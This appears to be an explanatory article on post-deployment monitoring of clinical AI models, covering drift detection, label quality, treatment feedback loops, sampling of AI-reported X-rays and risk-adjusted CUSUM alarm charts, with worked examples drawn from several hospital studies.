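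In further experiments, the researchers replaced part of a sample with patients from a single group to see how much drift was needed for detection. Replacing 5% of the sample was enough when the new patients were aged 18 to 35, but 30% was needed when they were 65 and over. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this method might therefore notice an increase in younger patients long before a similar increase in older ones.

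Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each sample, the method detected an increase in male patients once the researchers had replaced 40% of one sample with images of men, but with 500 images it never did. It did detect the pandemic with samples of 500, which suggests that change was large. A big radiology provider might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, so a small hospital has to choose between slow detection and missing moderate drift.

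Drift detection can help even when a hospital has labels. Suppose, in an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, that staff check 90 men's cases and 10 women's cases each month to match the hospital's patient mix. The model is wrong for 8% of the men and 20% of the women, so the overall error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check will still give 9.2% until someone notices the shift and changes the sample.

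### Harmful shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues also measured whether the shifts they detected did harm. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team detected shifts by applying MMD to the model's outputs, the combination that had worked best on artificial changes.

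Some changes that sound important produced no detectable shift. When two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, for instance, the distribution of outputs stayed much the same. At another hospital, shifts did occur because doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (which helps rule out blood clots).

Those two shifts came with large drops in AUROC for some groups of patients. It fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for people with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. A hospital that tracked only its overall AUROC could have underestimated how much performance fell for these patients.

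Moving a model from community to academic hospitals produced a detectable shift, but moving one the other way did not. With that shift, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients die, fell by 0.26, so whether the shift was harmful to them depended on the measure.

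The team also tested remedies. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, although a model trained only on community data did slightly better at community hospitals. Adding more community data during fine-tuning consistently made the model worse at academic hospitals.

To study changes over time, the researchers simulated running the model from March 2019 to August 2020 and retraining it whenever they detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best results came from testing for shifts in 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retraining on the latest 60 days of data. Longer training periods caused the model to overfit and lose what it had learned earlier.

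Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. Retraining may well have helped, but the size of the gain is probably an error. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to random, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. Retraining also needed labels, although detection did not, so a hospital that learns outcomes slowly could find a shift quickly and still have to wait to fix the model.

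### Checking a brain-bleed detector scan by scan

A drift measure describes a group of patients, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whether to trust the result for one scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues developed the Ensembled Monitoring Model to assess individual results (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Five models with different designs, all trained to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans, analyze the same scan as the hospital's detector, and the system counts how many agree with it.

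The method needs only the detector's final output, so it works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret. Fang and colleagues tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared detector.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. But all five models agreed with the detector on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong, or nearly a quarter. Most of these scans showed very small bleeds or something that closely resembled a bleed. Because the five models learned the same task, they can make the same errors as the detector.

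The system uses the count to rate confidence in the detector's result as increased, similar or decreased. When the detector reports a bleed, confidence decreases if at most two of the five models agree. When it reports no bleed, confidence decreases only if all five disagree. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would improve over the detector alone if radiologists corrected the errors in the decreased-confidence group, and compared this with the share of unnecessary warnings, where the detector had been right.

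| Share of scans with a bleed | Gain when detector reports a bleed | Unnecessary warnings | Gain when detector reports no bleed | Unnecessary warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, many of the detector's positive results are wrong, so they are worth checking. Its negative results are nearly always right, and at 5% prevalence the unnecessary warnings about them outnumber the gains. An outpatient clinic might therefore show warnings only for positive results. The gains are an upper limit because they assume that a radiologist who sees a warning always reaches the right answer.

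A hospital also needs labelled scans to train the five models. The researchers used 18,370, although the benefit of adding more began to level off after about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race. The 2025 study proposed tracking the rate of agreement over weeks to detect drift, but did not test this.

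### When drift is harmless and when harm leaves no drift

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed that drift can leave a model's outputs unchanged. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that reduce each image to 1,024 features and combine them using fixed weights. Some changes to the features cancel out in the combination. The researchers made six such changes, and every output stayed the same. Monitoring the features detected all six changes, while monitoring the outputs detected none.

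They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. Feature monitoring signalled a change in 97% of cases and output monitoring in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score worsened (the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). The strength of the feature signal predicted this no better than a simple average did. For losses in AUROC, however, one of the feature signals was the best predictor.

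Both classifiers fell below the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75, and the alterations were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a working hospital. Still, the six cancelled changes show that real drift can be harmless. If only the inputs have changed, it makes sense to look for a technical cause first. The hospital has a stronger reason to obtain labels quickly if the outputs have changed too.

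A model's performance can also fall without tests on its inputs detecting a change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. The classifier's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but KS tests on the three most important inputs found no significant change.

An overall drift index can also miss changes in small groups. At Mount Sinai, evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of them, but they missed 58.5%. Even if evening clinics doubled in size, the index would barely change. Hospitals can monitor such groups separately, but only if they know which ones matter. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often haven't measured or identified the characteristics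 that define these groups.

None of these measures can detect pure concept drift. Suppose the hospital with the deterioration model introduces a drug that halves the risk of deterioration without changing any of the model's inputs. The model still flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, but only 150 of them would now deteriorate without further treatment, instead of 300. Positive predictive value has fallen from 30% to 15%. Because the inputs and the model are the same, the scores are too, and PSI, the KS test and MMD have nothing to detect. Only outcomes can reveal the problem, so the hospital has to check them on a regular schedule even when these measures show no drift.

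## Measuring accuracy when treatment changes the outcome

To check a model against outcomes, a hospital needs a label for each prediction it evaluates. It usually takes these labels from records that staff made for other reasons, such as diagnosis codes entered for billing or results of blood tests ordered to choose a drug. These records become available after different delays and contain different errors.

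| Label | Usual wait | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | Until staff code the stay, often after discharge | Follows billing rules, omits conditions nobody coded |
| Laboratory result | Hours to days | Contaminated samples, no result for untested patients |
| Radiology report | Minutes to days | The radiologist misses something, or software misreads the text |
| Second reading by an expert | As long as it takes to arrange | Experts disagree, and can't reread everything |
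| Later event, such as death or readmission | The whole prediction period | Treatment prevents the event, or it happens at another hospital |

When the outcome takes a long time to observe, Feng and colleagues suggest using a substitute that arrives sooner. For their example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well it predicts 5-day survival. A fall in that measure would be an early sign of trouble, and a false alarm would do little harm.

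Some labels also depend on decisions about care. Suppose the hospital with the invented deterioration model counts death, cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care as deterioration. When intensive care is full, fewer patients are transferred there, so fewer count as having deteriorated, even if patients are just as ill.

Laboratory results can be wrong too. Doctors order blood cultures to look for bacteria in the bloodstream, but bacteria from the skin can contaminate the sample. The trial protocol *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* reports that 30% to 55% of positive cultures are contaminated. The developers of the model in that trial classed certain microorganisms as contaminants, but they acknowledge in *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* that the same organisms can cause real infections,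 for example in patients with artificial heart valves.

Radiology reports are free text, so a person or program must turn them into labels. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) review a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues that used ChatGPT to monitor an AI tool that detects brain bleeds. The researchers monitored radiology reports and adjudicated cases, and found that false positives varied with the scanner's manufacturer and with image artifacts. They also found a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a wrong result because a machine produced it. If a radiologist accepts a false positive and writes it into the report, the label will also be wrong, and the detector's error will be counted as a correct result.

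When a condition is rare, even a few errors by the software that reads the reports can make a detector look much less sensitive than it is. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and a detector catches 450 of them and wrongly flags 475 other scans. Its sensitivity is 90%. If the software gets 2% of the reports wrong at random, about 180 scans that the detector correctly left unflagged will be labeled "bleed" and look like misses. Measured sensitivity falls to 66%, while positive predictive value stays at 49%. The hospital should have someone reread a sample of the apparent misses before concluding that the detector is at fault.

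### Why calibration can worsen while discrimination holds

If deterioration becomes half as common at every level of risk, the model's scores are twice as high as they should be. The scores still rank patients in the same order, so AUROC barely changes.

Chi and colleagues found this pattern in a 2022 study of clinical prediction models. Calibration deteriorated while discrimination stayed relatively stable, according to El Arab and colleagues' summary. Chi and colleagues linked the deterioration to changes in the event rate, the mix of patients, and the relation between predictors and outcome.

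The simulation study *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* quantifies the first of these causes. When the event rate rose or fell, the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival data, averaged 0.81 in the final period whether or not the researchers had updated the model. But without updates, the calibration intercept, which is zero when predicted risks are right on average, moved further from zero at each prediction time.

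A simple check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of events. If the deterioration model predicts 390 events and the hospital records 195, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5. The check needs a fair number of patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, checked calibration in windows of 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 at a time. The invented hospital would need about ten weeks to admit 2,000 patients, of whom about 78 would deteriorate without treatment.

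### A year of blood cultures in Amsterdam

In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will be positive. It is meant to discourage cultures that are unlikely to find anything. From October 2021 to September 2022, the model ran in the background at Amsterdam UMC. Physicians couldn't see its predictions, so it didn't affect who got a culture or what happened next.

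The study covered 3,035 visits. AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with the original validations, with monthly values from 0.68 to 0.86. The Brier score averaged 0.10. Neither measure crossed its control chart limits, even though the share of patients admitted to hospital crossed its own and 328 of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. Cultures were also positive more often than in the training data (13.4% against 11.5%).

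Schinkel and colleagues conclude that the model was stable and needed no recalibration. The evidence for stable discrimination is fairly good, but a moderate decline might not show up on a monthly chart. An average month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so chance alone would spread the monthly AUROC over roughly 0.68 to 0.88, close to the range they observed.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. Schinkel and colleagues treat the Brier score as a substitute for a calibration check, but the score also depends on discrimination and on how common the outcome is. A useless model that gave every patient a risk of 13.4% would score about 0.116, not much worse than 0.10. Comparing predicted and observed risks directly would have been more informative.

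### Small groups of patients

Overall figures can hide poor performance in some groups, as they did in the Toronto hospitals, but hospitals often don't measure groups separately. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023, describes current practice as maintaining one model for all patients.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a stricter approach for a cancer model. During a 77-day trial on live data, with outputs hidden from clinicians, the model's AUROC had to stay within 0.10 of the validated value, overall and for each sex, race, ethnicity and cancer type. The team also applied a four-fifths rule, which required each group's performance to be within 20% of every other group's.

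Rules like these are hard to apply to small groups. Suppose 5% of the deterioration model's patients belong to one ethnic minority, and the model works equally well for them. In a year it flags 50 of them, of whom 15 would deteriorate without treatment. The positive predictive value is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 44%. The group's value would fall below four-fifths of the hospital's 30% about one year in seven by chance alone. If the model's AUROC is around 0.85, the group's yearly AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, which is as large as the difference the limit allows.

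The hospital can pool several years of results, which slows detection, or combine its results with those of other hospitals, which mixes different kinds of care. It can also read the individual cases. Sometimes it can't identify which patients belong to the group. For example, the developers of the blood-culture model couldn't reliably test it on patients with particular illnesses or medications, because that information was in free text.

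### How successful treatment can look like model failure

Without treatment, 300 of the deterioration model's 1,000 flagged patients would deteriorate. If nurses respond to the clinical alerts and prevent half of these events, the hospital records only 150 deteriorations. Measured positive predictive value is then 15% instead of 30%, even though the model is as good as before and has flagged the same patients.

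Now suppose the clinical alerts prevent no deterioration, but the hospital admits healthier patients, so the number of cases falls by half, from 390 to 195. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 150 of the 195 patients who deteriorate and 714 of the other 9,805. Positive predictive value is 150 / 864, or about 17%.

Even a full year of data couldn't reliably distinguish 15% from 17%, but the hospital should respond differently in the two cases. In the first, it should keep the model as it is, because the clinical alerts prevent 150 deteriorations a year. In the second, the scores overstate the risk, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the model and reconsider the threshold.

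Outcomes among unflagged patients help distinguish the cases. The table adds a real failure, in which the model still flags 1,000 patients but identifies only half as many of those who will deteriorate.

| | Flagged | Events among flagged | Measured positive predictive value | Events among unflagged | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no treatment | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 90 (1.0%) | 77% |
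| Treatment prevents half the events among flagged patients | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 90 (1.0%) | 63% |
| Deterioration becomes half as common | 864 | 150 | 17% | 45 (0.5%) | 77% |
| Model catches half as many cases | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 240 (2.7%) | 38% |

The event rate among unflagged patients stays the same when treatment works, halves when deterioration becomes rarer, and nearly triples when the model fails. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proves in general that effective treatment leaves this rate unchanged, provided that the model affects care only through its clinical alerts. That condition would fail if nurses watched unflagged patients less closely or had less time for them.

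The comparison also takes time, because one month has too few events to separate the explanations. The hospital would expect seven or eight events among unflagged patients that month if treatment works and about four if deterioration is rarer, but chance could easily produce either number in either case. Treatment may also prevent events in the same year that healthier patients arrive, and the event rate among unflagged patients will then reflect only the healthier patients.

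Treatment also distorts comparisons between patient groups. Suppose nurses respond quickly to clinical alerts about one group and slowly to alerts about another. Fewer patients in the first group deteriorate, so the model's measured positive predictive value is lower for that group and the model appears to serve it badly. A hospital applying the four-fifths rule could then try to correct the model for the first group, even though those patients were getting better care.

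Treatment can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to move a stable patient to intensive care as a precaution, the transfer counts as a deterioration and the false positive is recorded as a true positive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious version of this problem. If a model predicts that certain patients will die despite intensive care, and they die after doctors withhold it, the predictions look accurate even for patients whom intensive care would have saved.

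### How large the distortion can be

Ansari and colleagues measured the effect on a published deterioration model with an AUROC of 0.86. Using real patient records, they simulated treatment for flagged patients who hadn't received any. They varied how often clinicians responded to an alert and how often the treatment worked. When a simulated treatment worked, they changed the patient's label from deteriorated to not deteriorated.

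As both rates approached 100%, measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, though the predictions hadn't changed. When treatment prevents nearly every event among high-scoring patients, most of those who still deteriorate have low scores, so the model appears to rank patients backwards. The bias is smaller at realistic rates, since no hospital prevents every event, but it grows as the model becomes more useful. A hospital that ignores this bias is therefore more likely to discard a model the more it helps.

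### When retraining does harm

If a model's positive predictive value falls to 15%, a hospital may retrain it on recent data. If treatment caused the fall, the new model will learn that patients like those the old model flagged have a 15% risk. Many will then score below the threshold, nurses will get no clinical alert, and the events that treatment had been preventing will return. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) call this influence of predictions on later labels a feedback loop.

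Kim and colleagues (2025) compared ways of monitoring deployed prediction models with such feedback loops. El Arab and colleagues report that, in this study, successful models could appear to get worse because the treatment they triggered had changed the outcomes, and that monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful decisions to retrain.

HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that, in a simulation of intensive care, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%. The retrained model would therefore catch the same share of deaths but produce more false positives.

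The simulation also showed that using one model can make another's labels unreliable. A mortality model built after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital with several models therefore needs to know which ones were in use when it collected the labels for each.

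Retraining is much safer when the model hasn't influenced the labels, as in the Amsterdam study. It can also help when the outcome has become rarer for reasons unrelated to the model. Before retraining, the hospital has to find out which situation it is in.

### Withholding some clinical alerts

The most direct way to learn what happens without a clinical alert is to withhold it for a random sample of flagged patients. The hospital hides these patients' scores from clinicians and counts how many deteriorate. Because the sample is random, these patients should resemble the other flagged patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically, but note that hospital quality improvement normally allows only minor variations on standard care.

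Suppose the hospital withholds clinical alerts for 100 of its 1,000 flagged patients. About 30 should deteriorate, giving a positive predictive value of 30%. The confidence interval would run from 22% to 40%, which rules out a true value of 15%. But clinical alerts would have prevented about 15 of those 30 deteriorations. Withholding clinical alerts for only 20 patients would lead to about three preventable deteriorations, but the interval would run from 15% to 52%, so the hospital would learn very little.

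The design also assumes that clinicians treat the hidden patients as they would have without the model. Nurses who have learned from earlier clinical alerts may spot such patients anyway, which would make the estimate too low.

The ethical objection is strongest once a model has become part of normal care. Before launch, nobody depends on the model, and the hospital can run it silently for every patient. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* bases the length of such a trial on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A silent trial of a later version doesn't solve the problem if the old model is still sending clinical alerts, because those alerts will change the labels used to test the new one.

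Withholding clinical alerts is easier to defend when there is real doubt about whether they help. After its silent evaluation, the blood-culture team ran a randomised trial comparing AI-assisted decisions with those of physicians alone.

### Modelling the treatment

A hospital can instead send every clinical alert and estimate what would have happened without them. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh proposed in 2019 that prediction models should include interventions as well as outcomes. Ansari and colleagues object that just adding treatment as an input can make predictions worse. Because doctors treat the sickest patients, an ordinary model learns that treatment goes with higher risk. It then raises the predicted risk for the patients whose events the treatment prevents.

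Their own method leaves the prediction model alone and corrects the measured figures:

Corrected positive predictive value = measured value − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients flagged)

The model's effect on the event rate is the average effect of treatment on treated patients times the share of patients treated after launch, minus the same product before launch. Suppose nobody received the treatment before launch, and afterwards 500 of the 10,000 patients receive it, which lowers their risk by 30 percentage points on average. The model's effect is then −0.30 × 5%, or −1.5 percentage points. If the hospital flags 10% of patients, the corrected positive predictive value is 15% − (−1.5% / 10%), or 30%. Similar formulas recover the original sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 93%.

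Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, including when a new test or second model also prompted treatment. But the researchers generated the data themselves and knew how treatment worked in it.

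A real hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records, accounting for everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. No test can confirm that it has accounted for everything. If the hospital in the example estimated the effect at 20 points instead of 30, the corrected value would be 25%. The error is smaller if the model leads to few extra treatments. For example, when intensive care is always full, a model can change which patients get beds but not how many do.

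This method doesn't withhold clinical alerts from any patient, but a mistaken correction can keep a bad model in use. If the model had failed and the treatment had no effect, the calculation would still raise 15% to a reassuring 30%. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or stay, but many deterioration models recalculate their scores every few minutes or hours. For now, it seems best suited to checking whether treatment could plausibly explain a decline.

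### Choosing outcomes that care affects less

Treatment can't change some labels, such as whether a brain scan shows a bleed or whether a blood sample already taken contains bacteria. This makes models that diagnose a present condition easier to monitor than models that predict a future one.

Even these labels can disappear when clinicians act on the model. If the Amsterdam model persuades physicians not to order cultures for low-risk patients, the hospital will never learn which of them had an infection. Its developers also expect the share of positive cultures to change, because physicians may be tempted to use it on a broader range of patients. A hospital could keep taking cultures from a random sample of low-risk patients, but those patients would then undergo tests, and sometimes receive antibiotics, that the model was meant to help them avoid.

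When a model predicts a future event, a hospital can look at what happens soon after the prediction, before treatment has had much time to work. Treatment is less likely to affect whether a patient has an abnormal blood result within an hour of the score than whether the patient dies within a week. This approach assumes that the early result and the later outcome stay closely linked. The hospital also has to measure the result equally often in flagged and unflagged patients. In Bern, doctors ordered more lactate tests after BEACON's clinical alerts, so flagged patients had more chances to have an abnormal result. Testing everyone on a schedule would remove that bias, but would mean extra blood tests for patients who don't need them.

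Total deaths or cardiac arrests are a poor measure of a model's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may not improve even with an accurate model, because clinicians distrust it or have no effective treatment, and they may improve because of the season or other changes in care.

### Sampling when no radiologist reads the scan

Radiology departments usually get labels as a by-product of care, because a radiologist reads every scan. If AI reports some scans on its own, those scans no longer get labels this way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that would issue a report when they find an X-ray normal and send the rest to radiologists. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report, but one such product, made by Oxipit, has European approval.

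Under this arrangement, radiologists would still catch the AI's false positives, but nobody would routinely check for its false negatives. Nash and colleagues consider it insufficient to wait for reports of harm, because staff seldom report incidents involving medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal.

Suppose the AI processes 40,000 X-rays a year. It reports 20,000 as normal and sends the rest to radiologists, who find abnormalities in 9,900. Radiologists also read a random 1,000 of the "normal" X-rays and find abnormalities in five. Each sampled X-ray represents 20, so the AI probably missed about 100. Estimated sensitivity is 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%. Because this estimate is based on five misses, the true figure could plausibly be from 97.7% to 99.7%.

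A change would also take a long time to show up in the sample. If the AI began to miss twice as many abnormalities, radiologists would find about ten misses a year instead of five, which is still less than one a month. A department could sample more heavily after a software update or from higher-risk patients, as long as it records each X-ray's chance of selection and weights the results to match. It could also track patients who come back with the same complaint. According to El Arab and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues (2023) combined that kind of tracking with second readings by consultants to look for cancers and other lesions that a skin-assessment tool had missed.

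The radiologists should not know which X-rays the AI has called normal, because knowing could make them less likely to see an abnormality. Feng and colleagues describe the same precaution for a model predicting delirium, where the people judging the outcome did not see its predictions. Mixing the sampled X-rays into the ordinary worklist would hide their origin. It would also keep radiologists in practice at recognising a normal chest, a skill that Nash and colleagues fear could suffer if the AI took all the normal cases.

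## Deciding when a change should raise an alarm

If radiologists reread 1,000 X-rays a year that an AI labeled normal, they might find five misses one year and nine the next. If the AI's true miss rate is five per 1,000, chance alone will produce nine or more misses about one year in 15. The hospital needs to set a rule in advance for when such a rise should trigger an alarm.

An alarm rule can raise a false alarm, miss a real change, or detect it late. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm whenever the weekly count of flagged patients reaches a threshold, and a fault makes the invented deterioration model flag 50% more patients than its usual 19 a week.

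| Threshold | False alarms without the fault | Average time to detect the fault | Chance of missing the fault for four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 a week | 6 a year | 1.3 weeks | 0.2% |
| 28 a week | 2 a year | 1.7 weeks | 3% |
| 33 a week | 1 in 7 years | 4.2 weeks | 33% |

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more real changes, and vice versa. To reduce both errors, the hospital needs more data or a method that makes better use of the data it has.

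### Six hundred checks a week

False alarms add up when a hospital runs many checks, even if each check raises only a few a year. Suppose a hospital has 20 models and runs 30 checks on each every week, covering inputs, outputs and patient groups. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the hospital will get an average of 20 × 30 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms a week while every model is working normally. Investigating each one for two hours would take 60 hours a week. If the checks are related, the average is the same, but the false alarms come in clusters.

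Staff are unlikely to keep investigating at that rate. The evidence for this comes from bedside monitors, so it applies only by analogy. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments* reports that 80% to 99% of bedside alarms are false or a nuisance, and describes staff becoming desensitised and responding more slowly. *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, a pilot trial on surgical wards, cites research showing that people respond infrequently to alarms they consider unreliable.

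The researchers in that trial delayed each pager message by 30 seconds to reduce false alarms. A hospital could similarly wait until a check fails two weeks in a row before raising an alarm. If the results are independent from week to week, this cuts false alarms from 30 a week to 1.5 (600 × 0.05 × 0.05), but it delays every detection by at least a week. The hospital could also lower the false alarm rate of each check to 0.1%, which gives 0.6 false alarms a week but misses more of the smaller changes. It could also drop checks that nobody would act on without losing any useful alarms.

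### The risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart

A weekly threshold applies to each week's count separately. With a threshold of 28, the deterioration model could flag 25 patients every week for a year without triggering an alarm, even though such a run would be extremely unlikely by chance.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. For a measure such as patients' average age, the software subtracts the expected value and a small allowance from each new value, then adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the customary settings for detecting data drift in medical AI: an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the running sum reaches four standard deviations.

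Outcomes need a further adjustment because patients differ in risk. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts the chart for patients' risk and tests it on data from a UK heart surgery centre. On an unadjusted chart, an experienced surgeon appeared to do worse than the others and the trainees appeared to do better. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the experienced surgeon operated on sicker patients and the trainees on healthier ones. FAMOS, the radiology monitoring service, also uses a cumulative sum chart.

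For a clinical AI model, the expected probability p can be the model's own predicted risk. The chart compares two explanations for each outcome. Either the prediction is right, or the patient's true odds are R times the predicted odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the predicted odds are p / (1 − p). Multiplying them by R and converting back to a probability gives:

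q = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

If the patient deteriorates, the second explanation gave that outcome a probability of q and the first gave it p. The ratio q / p simplifies to R / (1 − p + Rp). If the patient doesn't deteriorate, the ratio is (1 − q) / (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 / (1 − p + Rp). The chart adds the natural logarithm of the ratio:

- If the outcome occurs, add ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)).
- If it doesn't, add ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)).

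With p = 0.1 and R = 2, these scores are about 0.598 and −0.095. The following table shows seven patients, with R = 2 throughout.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Deteriorated? | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | −0.095 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 10% | No | −0.095 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 30% | No | −0.262 | 0.241 |
| 5 | 5% | Yes | +0.644 | 0.885 |
| 6 | 30% | Yes | +0.431 | 1.316 |
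| 7 | 10% | No | −0.095 | 1.221 |

Patient 5 adds more to the sum than patient 6 because a deterioration is more surprising in a low-risk patient. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a final sum of 1.221 means that the outcomes of patients 2 to 7 are about 3.4 times (e^1.221) as likely if the odds have doubled as they are if the predictions are right. This is weak evidence; Steiner and colleagues set their alarm limit at 4.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 90.

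The reset at zero stops a good period from hiding a later problem. If every patient has a 10% risk and the predictions are right, the average score is −0.026. Without the reset, 1,000 such patients would take the sum to about −26. If the odds then doubled, the average score would be only +0.031, and the sum would take about 850 more patients to get back to zero.

With R = 2, the chart detects outcomes that are more common than predicted. The hospital needs a second chart with R below 1, such as 0.5, to detect outcomes that are less common than predicted.

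Treatment complicates both charts. If nurses prevent half the deteriorations among flagged patients, the first chart will tend to stay near zero for those patients even if the model underestimates their risk. One solution is to chart only the unflagged patients, of whom 1% normally deteriorate. If the model catches half as many cases as before, 2.7% of them will deteriorate. The average score would then be about 0.0085 per patient, so the sum would take roughly 530 unflagged patients, or three weeks, to reach 4.5.

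In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) ask how many patients a model must misclassify before a hospital can statistically detect a decline in its performance. In this example, about 14 unflagged patients would deteriorate in the three weeks, compared with the usual five. The model would therefore miss about nine extra patients before the alarm, and a few more while staff waited for outcomes to be recorded.

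### Setting the limit by simulation

A limit of 4.5 has no special status. A hospital can find its own by simulating a model that hasn't changed:

1. Draw a year's worth of patients at random from the baseline, with their predicted risks.
2. Give each patient a random outcome that occurs with the predicted probability.
3. Run the chart over these patients and record its highest value.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and choose the limit that only 5% of the simulated years reach.

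The hospital can then repeat the simulation with doubled odds to see how long detection takes. If the delay is unacceptable, the hospital has to accept more false alarms or find more data.

In *Inspecting the quality of care*, Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues (2023) used this approach for bowel cancer surgery at 71 Dutch hospitals. They simulated hospitals where nothing had changed and set limits that at most 5% of them would cross in three years. They recommend a separate limit for each hospital, since a hospital that treats more patients has more opportunities to cross a given limit by chance.

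Steiner and colleagues instead calculated the average number of patients between false alarms. With their alarm limit of 4.5, the average was about 9,600 patients, or one false alarm every nine years at the heart surgery centre. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year and the same mix of risks would have about one a year. When the odds of death doubled, the chart took an average of 215 patients to detect the change. A simpler chart that added up observed minus expected deaths took 485 patients at the same false alarm rate.

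A hospital that borrows an alarm threshold from elsewhere should first test it on its own stable data. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used cumulative sum charts on synthetic data to track differences in error rates between patient groups. At the study's reference threshold, the charts raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. Both kinds of error depended much more on the simulated patient cohort than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one cohort did not work reliably on another.

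### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm when nothing has changed, but only if staff run it once on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. If they run it every week on new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that with daily tests, a false alarm within a year is almost certain.

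Repeatedly testing a growing dataset inflates the false positive rate less than testing new data each time, because each test reuses most of the earlier data, but the inflation is still substantial. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers who tested their data up to 100 times, stopping if the result became significant, got a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

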